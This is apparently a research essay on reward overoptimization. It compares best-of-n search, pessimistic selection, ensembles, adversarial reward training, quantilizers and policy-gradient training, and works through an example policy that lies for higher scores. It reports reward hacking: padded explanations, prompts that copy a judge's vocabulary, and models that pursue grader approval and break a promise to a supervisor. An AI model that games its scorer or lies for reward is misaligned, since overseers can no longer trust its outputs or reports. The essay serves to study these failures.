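On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. The theory also shows that for any method that uses the proxy and the reference policy, there is a case in which the result falls short of some better policy by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²), where C is that better policy's coverage.

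Average coverage gives weak protection against rare violations. Under a bound from Wachi and colleagues, a selection rule with C = 10 can raise a policy's rate of lying from 0.1% of replies to 9.6%. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% would require C below about 1.08, which allows hardly any selection. The cutoff rule does somewhat better than this general bound because it also limits how much more likely each reply can become.

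Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the chi-squared method too conservative, although Block also worked on it. They say it treats all unusual replies as suspect, including good ones, and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Their alternative, caution, lowers the score of each reply that looks unfamiliar:

1. Take the internal representation of a reply from one layer of the reward model.
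2. Train a small network to predict that representation, using ordinary replies from the policy.
3. For each new candidate, measure the network's prediction error.
4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the candidate's score and return the highest result.

The network is expected to predict well for familiar replies and badly for unfamiliar ones. Yu, Wu and Block trained it only on replies to GSM8K problems and tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at n = 512.

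| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks outside mathematics, and the reward model was so unreliable there that penalizing strangeness could not compensate.

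A larger network predicted the representations more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because it also predicted those of strange replies well, which made them harder to detect. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from a preference for correctly formatted answers.

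Yu, Wu and Block expect the method to work for safety tasks too, but they did not test it on any. A rule against lying is difficult for the method because a lie can look ordinary. If the policy often tells a particular lie, the network will have learned to predict it, and caution will not lower its score. Caution may instead lower the score of an honest reply in an unusual style.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

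Several reward models may be harder to exploit than one. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four of the five models fail to detect the lie and score it 8, while the fifth scores it 2. All five score the excellent reply 3. The lie's average is 6.8, so it wins. Taking the lowest score instead gives the lie a 2, so the excellent reply wins. The variance of the lie's scores is 5.76. Subtracting half of that from the average leaves 3.9, so the lie still wins. Subtracting all of it leaves 1.0, so the excellent reply wins.

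In the best-of-n experiments, ensembles improved the final true score over a single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization at any n they tested when they used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty, but the plain average still overoptimized with noisy labels. Four or five models seemed to be enough.

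An ensemble fails when all its members make the same mistake. Models trained on the same comparisons may all overlook a kind of lie that those comparisons didn't contain, and then even the lowest score is too high.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement between reward models to find and correct errors. They train an attacking policy to write replies that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. They add about 1,000 of these replies to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary reply, and train the target again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

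The attacks exposed faults in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to replies without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks they examined had worked on the target model.

Adversarial training let reinforcement learning continue for two to three times as many steps before the results got worse, but it took about three times as much computation and improved the best result only slightly. Bukharin and colleagues did not test the new reward models with best-of-n, and their method misses errors that both reward models share. A developer looking for gaps in a rule against lying would need to replace the second reward model with an independent check for lies.

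Their measurements also help explain when disagreement is useful. Its correlation with quality was almost zero (−0.05) among ordinary replies but −0.70 among the attacker's replies. Disagreement is therefore a poor guide to the quality of typical candidates, but it can identify bad ones in the upper tail, from which a strong search selects.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, draws at random from the high-scoring options instead of always picking the top one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the draw as coming from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by score, with the options' relative probabilities preserved. For a language model, the base distribution is the reference policy. A developer can approximate a 1% quantilizer by drawing 10,000 replies from that policy, keeping the 100 with the highest scores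 and choosing one of them at random.

A quantilizer makes no reply more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the policy. If a fraction p of the policy's replies are lies, at most p/q of the quantilizer's replies are lies, however replies are scored. Best-of-n with n = 1/q gives the same guarantee. But extra draws make best-of-n select more strongly, while they only bring a quantilizer with a fixed q closer to its intended distribution.

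In the three-reply example with a penalty of 4, the lie makes up 0.1 percentage points of the top 1%, and excellent replies make up the other 0.9. A 1% quantilizer therefore lies 10% of the time, close to the 9.5% for best-of-100. The table shows other values of q, again counting a lie as worth −2.

| Fraction kept (q) | Lying rate | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.02 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.17 |
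| 1% | 10% | 2.50 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −2.00 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even without inspecting any of them. It warns that as the fraction shrinks, results seem to improve while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden. In the table, the average more than doubles as the fraction falls from 10% to 1%, then collapses soon afterwards. *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its risk. For a language model, estimating the risk means measuring p, which takes the large samples described above.

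*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for agents that observe false rewards in some states. The agent explores every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward this high. If 1% of states are corrupt and δ = 0.9, the agent has at most a 10% chance of settling in a corrupt state, so its average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can end up with almost no true reward.

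### Choosing between a limit and a repair

The right fix depends on why forbidden replies score highest. The table compares lying rates in the three-reply example under two penalties. The soft and chi-squared rules use the settings given above and unlimited draws.

| Selection rule | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 0.003% |
| Soft best-of-n | 1.9% | 0.3% |
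| Chi-squared pessimism | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% quantilizer | 10% | 0% |

With a penalty of 4, the highest-scoring answer breaks the rule. Under every limit in the table, the system lies less often than with best-of-1,000 but more often than the policy does without search. If someone later increases n, raises s or lowers q, the system will lie more often. The developer should change the encoding, here by raising the penalty above 5, or above 7 to protect small batches as well.

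With a penalty of 6, the highest-scoring reply is sound. If the scores are accurate, the soft and chi-squared rules only make the system less honest than best-of-1,000. They help when the scores are noisy, because a strong search would otherwise pick the replies with the largest scoring errors. To distinguish noise from a bad encoding, the developer can rescore the top forbidden replies with reward models trained on different comparisons. If most of them drop in the ranking, the original scores were probably noisy, and a limit or an ensemble should help. If they stay at the top, the models may share the same error, or the encoding may really rank those replies highly.

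If a filter lets violations through, the filter is the first thing to repair. When a 1% quantilizer follows the earlier filter, which misses one lie in ten, 1% of replies contain a lie. A filter that misses one lie in a hundred reduces this to 0.1% without weakening the search.

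## Whether search or training does more to expose the encoding

In the three-reply example, best-of-1,000 returns a lie 63% of the time under a penalty of 4 and 0.003% of the time under a penalty of 6. A developer could instead train the policy on the score with either penalty and draw a single reply to each prompt. If the rate of lying then differed just as clearly between the two penalties, the claim that search reveals more about the score than training does would be wrong.

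### The argument for search

The main reason to expect search to expose more of the encoding is that a planner optimizes from scratch for each new case, while a trained network has to generalize from its training data. The LessWrong post *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* adds that extra computing power lets a planner search further but mainly makes a trained network a better model of its data. The network should therefore produce few bad solutions if the data contain few.

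Several commenters on the post disputed the contrast. One argued that a network might do something close to a search internally, since nobody knows what architecture that would require. Another pointed out that language models can plan in writing, because each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. A third argued that developers would use extra computing power in reinforcement learning mostly to generate more experience, and that with enough experience, the bad solutions a planner would find would enter the training data too. Removing them could then be as hard as keeping a planner away from them.

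Some writers on AI safety argue that an agent that wants only a good verdict from its grader gains by finding plans that the grader overrates. For example, a child who wants his mother to believe that he works hard may learn to deceive her, while a child who wants to work hard may misjudge a plan but isn't looking for plans that fool anyone. They conclude that a developer should not build an agent that searches over all plans for the highest grade, because an agent clever enough to look for a grader's mistakes can fool any grader.

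Critics replied that the developer has to instil the second child's values and can get them wrong. A child who learned to value difficult work might enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fell. They also said that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit it. Considering just two or three plans is safe only if whatever produced those plans is safe.

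Best-of-n picks out the replies that its scorer overrates, even though it has no aims. Training uses the same scores to change how the policy tends to respond. This need not create an agent that aims for high scores, and experiments would have to show whether it does in practice.

### What training has exposed on its own

Training can cause overoptimization even without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on people's comparisons of replies, making preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how far the policy could move from its starting point.

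Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With the loosest limits, the models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in the same distance did about equally well. Correcting for summary length did not remove the decline. So a policy can overoptimize a learned preference during training even when no program ranks its replies. But the experiment measured the quality of summaries, and nobody had written a rule into the comparisons.

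Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing encodings in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a model to explain the decisions of programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on up to ten features of the situation, such as the tool and the user's authority. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, a computer can work out exactly which features mattered to each decision. The true score is high when an explanation cites all the features in a minimal sufficient reason and no irrelevant ones.

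They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against faulty versions of this score for 150 steps and recorded the true score, which started at 0.731. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, the chance that it gives the worse of two test explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half.

| Score used in training | Selection error | Final true score (one or two runs) |
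|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Groups similar features together | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (recall only) | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

When the score checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, the model learned to cite more features than it needed. In one late example, it cited eight when three would have been enough. On held-out cases in the first run, this score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The gap was visible in a single draw from the trained model.

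The score that checked only the decision had the largest selection error, but training hardly exploited that error. Almost every explanation got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. Best-of-n wouldn't have exposed the error either, because it would have chosen at random among tied explanations.

Measuring the selection error is much like running a best-of-2 test on explanations that the researchers wrote in advance. The selection error, combined with the direction of the errors and how often the scores tied, predicted the kind of failure that training produced. This suggests that a developer can find some gaps just by comparing texts, if someone thinks to include a padded explanation among them.

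The size of the damage was much less predictable. In the original setup, the sufficiency check lowered the true score by 0.218 points compared with training on the exact score. In ten runs on a second implementation, the reduction was between 0.017 and 0.096 points. The true score was lower in all ten runs, but by more than two standard errors in only seven. Arunkumar and colleagues tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

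Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether training produces models that aim for what they think a grader rewards. They made two copies of each of several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They then trained the copies on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, graders reward one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other set swaps these preferences.

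The grader gap is how often the first copy uses the style minus how often the second does. A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. The gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints. It rose in the same way when the documents set the grader against other authorities, such as users, but stayed small when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its scorers. Its average gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

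The measure also covered honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected the late checkpoint's willingness to break the promise much more than the early checkpoint's.

This is evidence that training can produce a policy that pursues high scores within a single reply, which would make the contrast between search and trained habits less sharp. But the researchers instilled the beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that such a model would find a gap in the score its developers had written.

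### Three rounds of best-of-10

Training can also reproduce search exactly. A developer could run best-of-10, train the policy until it gives each reply as often as the search returned it, and then repeat the process with the new policy.

Let F be the probability that one reply from the original policy scores no higher than some value s. The best of ten replies scores no higher than s only if all ten do, which has probability F¹⁰. After perfect training, a single reply from the new policy has this same probability of scoring no higher than s. The second round raises it to the tenth power, giving F¹⁰⁰, and the third gives F¹⁰⁰⁰, which is also the probability for best-of-1,000 from the original policy. This holds for every s, so the two procedures return each reply equally often.

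Training and search expose the same gap. With a penalty of 4, the lying rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 9.5%, then 63% over the three rounds. With a penalty of 6, it rises to 0.9% and then 3.5%, but falls to 0.003% in the third round.

Three rounds of best-of-10 training match a best-of-1,000 search using 30 draws per prompt in total, while the search needs 1,000 for every new question. Three more rounds would match best-of-1,000,000, which is rarely practical as a search. In general, k rounds of best-of-n can return a reply with original probability p at most nᵏp of the time. A lie that appears in one in a million of the original policy's replies could therefore become common after six rounds of best-of-10, while a single best-of-1,000 search would return it for at most one in a thousand prompts.

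Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a trained network can also carry what it has learned over to other prompts, whereas best-of-n starts again with each prompt. This is the main difference from the ideal calculation, and it can make lies more or less common. If a flattering lie is common on a few training prompts and very rare on the rest, a trained network may learn it from the few and use it everywhere. But suppose the developer trains on only 100 prompts like the one in the example. After the first round, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 selected replies contains the lie, even with a penalty of 4. The network then gets no example of the lie and may become less likely to tell it.

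### Why training can miss a rare lie

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that raises the average score fastest. These methods can behave very differently from repeated best-of-n. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows which replies gain probability under them and how errors in the score change the result.

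An error can be harmful, benign or even beneficial, depending on the initial policy:

- It is harmful if a bad reply gets the highest score. It can also be harmful if a bad reply gets a middling score and is more likely than the best reply, because training may get stuck on it.
- It is usually benign if it affects only replies that score below the policy's average, or replies that the policy almost never gives.
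- It can be beneficial if it gives a low score to a mediocre reply, because training is then less likely to get stuck on that reply before it finds the best one.

The reason is that a policy gradient raises a reply's logit, the adjustable number behind its probability, at a rate of

probability of the reply × (its score − the average score).

This formula applies when each reply has its own logit. In the three-reply example with a penalty of 4, the average score starts at 1.023. The excellent reply's logit initially rises at 0.01 × (3 − 1.023), or about 0.020. The lie scores higher, but its logit initially rises at only 0.001 × (4 − 1.023), or about 0.003.

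Under the formula, the excellent reply grows to half of all replies while the lying rate is still about 0.6%. The lying rate then falls to about 0.06%, below where it started. The lie eventually takes over, but only after roughly 80 times as much training as the excellent reply needed to reach half. With a penalty of 6, the lying rate peaks at about 0.5% and then falls permanently. For most of the run, someone who sampled one reply per prompt would struggle to tell the two penalties apart.

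A search run after training can still find the gap. If the developer stops training at the lowest point under the penalty of 4, the model lies in 0.06% of single replies, but best-of-1,000 from that model would return a lie about 43% of the time. Training can also reduce what a later search finds. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a decline in best-of-n results at large n after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and proposes training the model directly for best-of-n.

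Shang and colleagues also prove a general result about rare errors. Suppose two scores differ only on a set of replies with initial probability p, and the largest difference is Δ. If training lasts for time T, the two trained policies differ by at most ε in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of replies, provided that

p ≤ 2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T)),

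where B limits how strongly any reply depends on the weights. With Δ and B equal to 1, keeping the difference below 1% requires p to be below about 9 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 1, and below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at T = 2.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. Two scores that differ only on rare replies select the same candidate unless one of those replies is in the batch, so the results differ by at most np. Rare differences therefore have little effect under either method when the budget is small enough, but they can have a larger effect as the budget grows. The result for training doesn't rule out a rare difference affecting the outcome if training lasts long enough.

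The theory uses exact gradients and a single prompt, and the calculation treats the three replies as unrelated. In a real network, making one reply more likely also changes the probability of similar replies. An excellent answer and a flattering lie may both be warm and confident, so training on the first could make the second more common.

Experiments with real models support part of the theory. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for following just one could leave the model following only the easier one, while giving marks only for following both could teach it to follow both.

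They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. A measure of reward model quality that ignored errors below the policy's average usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to errors on improbable replies did not consistently help. The claim that rare errors do little harm in training is therefore proven in a simple setting, but these experiments give it only limited support.

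### Whether encodings converge as optimizers improve

If two encodings have the same optimum, stronger optimization should make their results more alike. Penalties of 6 and 8 both rank the excellent reply first, but 8 also ranks the lie below the ordinary reply. At n = 95, the system therefore lies in about 3.5% of replies under a penalty of 6 and almost never under 8. At n = 1,000, the difference falls to 0.003 percentage points. Penalties of 4 and 6 have different optima, so their results differ more as n grows.

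Better learned optimizers should have the same effect. They would remove differences that arise because a weak optimizer stops short of the optimum, and increase the differences between optima. The conclusion depends on several assumptions.

Each encoding must have either a single best reply or tied best replies that all obey or all break the rule, and the optimizer must be able to reach a best reply. In the policy gradient calculation, the penalties of 4 and 6 have different optima but give similar results for a long time, because training settles on the excellent reply under both.

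The optimum must also stay the same as the optimizer becomes able to find rarer replies. Suppose the policy tells another lie, with a task score of 12, once in ten million replies. After a penalty of 6, that lie still scores 6, twice as much as the excellent reply. An exact filter and the penalty of 6 would therefore give nearly the same results at n = 1,000 but very different ones at n = 100 million.

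A trained network also has to generalize the optimum to new cases. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent trained on a game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Running to the right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in training, but they lead to different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else. If a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, two encodings can also produce the same behaviour because the model has the same beliefs about both.

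The evidence on stronger learners is mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the faulty sufficiency check did no clear damage to one small model that started with a true score of 0.672. When they first trained the model to 0.764, the check caused damage of 0.087 points. But Rafailov and colleagues found that their largest model overoptimized less than their smallest, and Gao and colleagues found no difference in how fast two sizes of policy exploited a proxy. None of these experiments varied a penalty for breaking a rule.

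### An experiment that would decide

A commenter on *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* suggested comparing reinforcement learning without a KL penalty with rejection sampling from the same reward model. To test the claim about encodings, the comparison also needs two versions of a rule:

1. Choose one starting policy, a set of prompts on which lying can raise the task score, and a check for lies that plays no part in the scores.
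2. Write two scores that differ only in the penalty for lying. One penalty should be slightly too small to outweigh the benefit of the best lie, and the other slightly too large for that lie to win, as with 4 and 6 in the example.
3. Run best-of-n with each score at many values of n.
4. Train copies of the policy on each score, save checkpoints, and draw one reply per prompt from each checkpoint.
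5. Under each penalty, compare search and training at the same average proxy score.
6. Measure how much more often the system lies under the smaller penalty than under the larger one.

If that difference is consistently larger for search, search exposes the encoding more. If the differences are about equal, only the amount of optimization matters. The experiment should include prompts absent from training, to test what the network carries over to new prompts, and several training runs, to show how much the results depend on chance.

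The three-reply example shows why the training method matters. The table gives lying rates when the average proxy score is 2.75 under each penalty.

| Method | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 6 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n (n = 148 and 198) | 13.8% | 2.5% | 11.3 |
| Ideal KL-penalized solution | 35.7% | 0.3% | 35.4 |
| Policy gradient, no KL penalty | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1 |

Search exposes the gap much more than policy gradient training does at this score, but much less than the ideal solution that KL-penalized training aims for. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the ideal solution also depends on how far ahead the lie scores. Repeated best-of-10 with perfect training would follow the same curve as best-of-n.

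The result also depends on the score used to compare the methods. With a penalty of 4, no honest reply scores more than 3, so the average can reach 3.6 only if at least 60% of replies are lies. At that average, search and every form of training would expose the gap. A fair experiment should therefore compare the methods at several scores, including ones that the policy can reach without lying.

A brief search of the literature found no study with this design. The closest, by Wahi, compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its replies and rewriting its prompt. Wahi shows mathematically that distance from the original policy can't rank these methods by how vulnerable they are. A method may move the policy far from the original but towards replies that are scored accurately, while a small change can favour nearby replies that are scored wrongly.

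Wahi illustrates this with calculated distributions and reports no new experiments on language models. But the paper describes a prompt revision that raised a judge's approval of a system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A developer can therefore expose a gap in a score by revising the prompt, without changing the weights or ranking several replies to each question.

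The programs used by Arunkumar and colleagues could provide much of what the experiment needs. They include an exact true score, several faulty versions of it and trained models for each. Running best-of-n from the same starting model would add the missing comparison. However, the experiment would test a rule about citing the real reasons for a decision, rather than a rule against lying.
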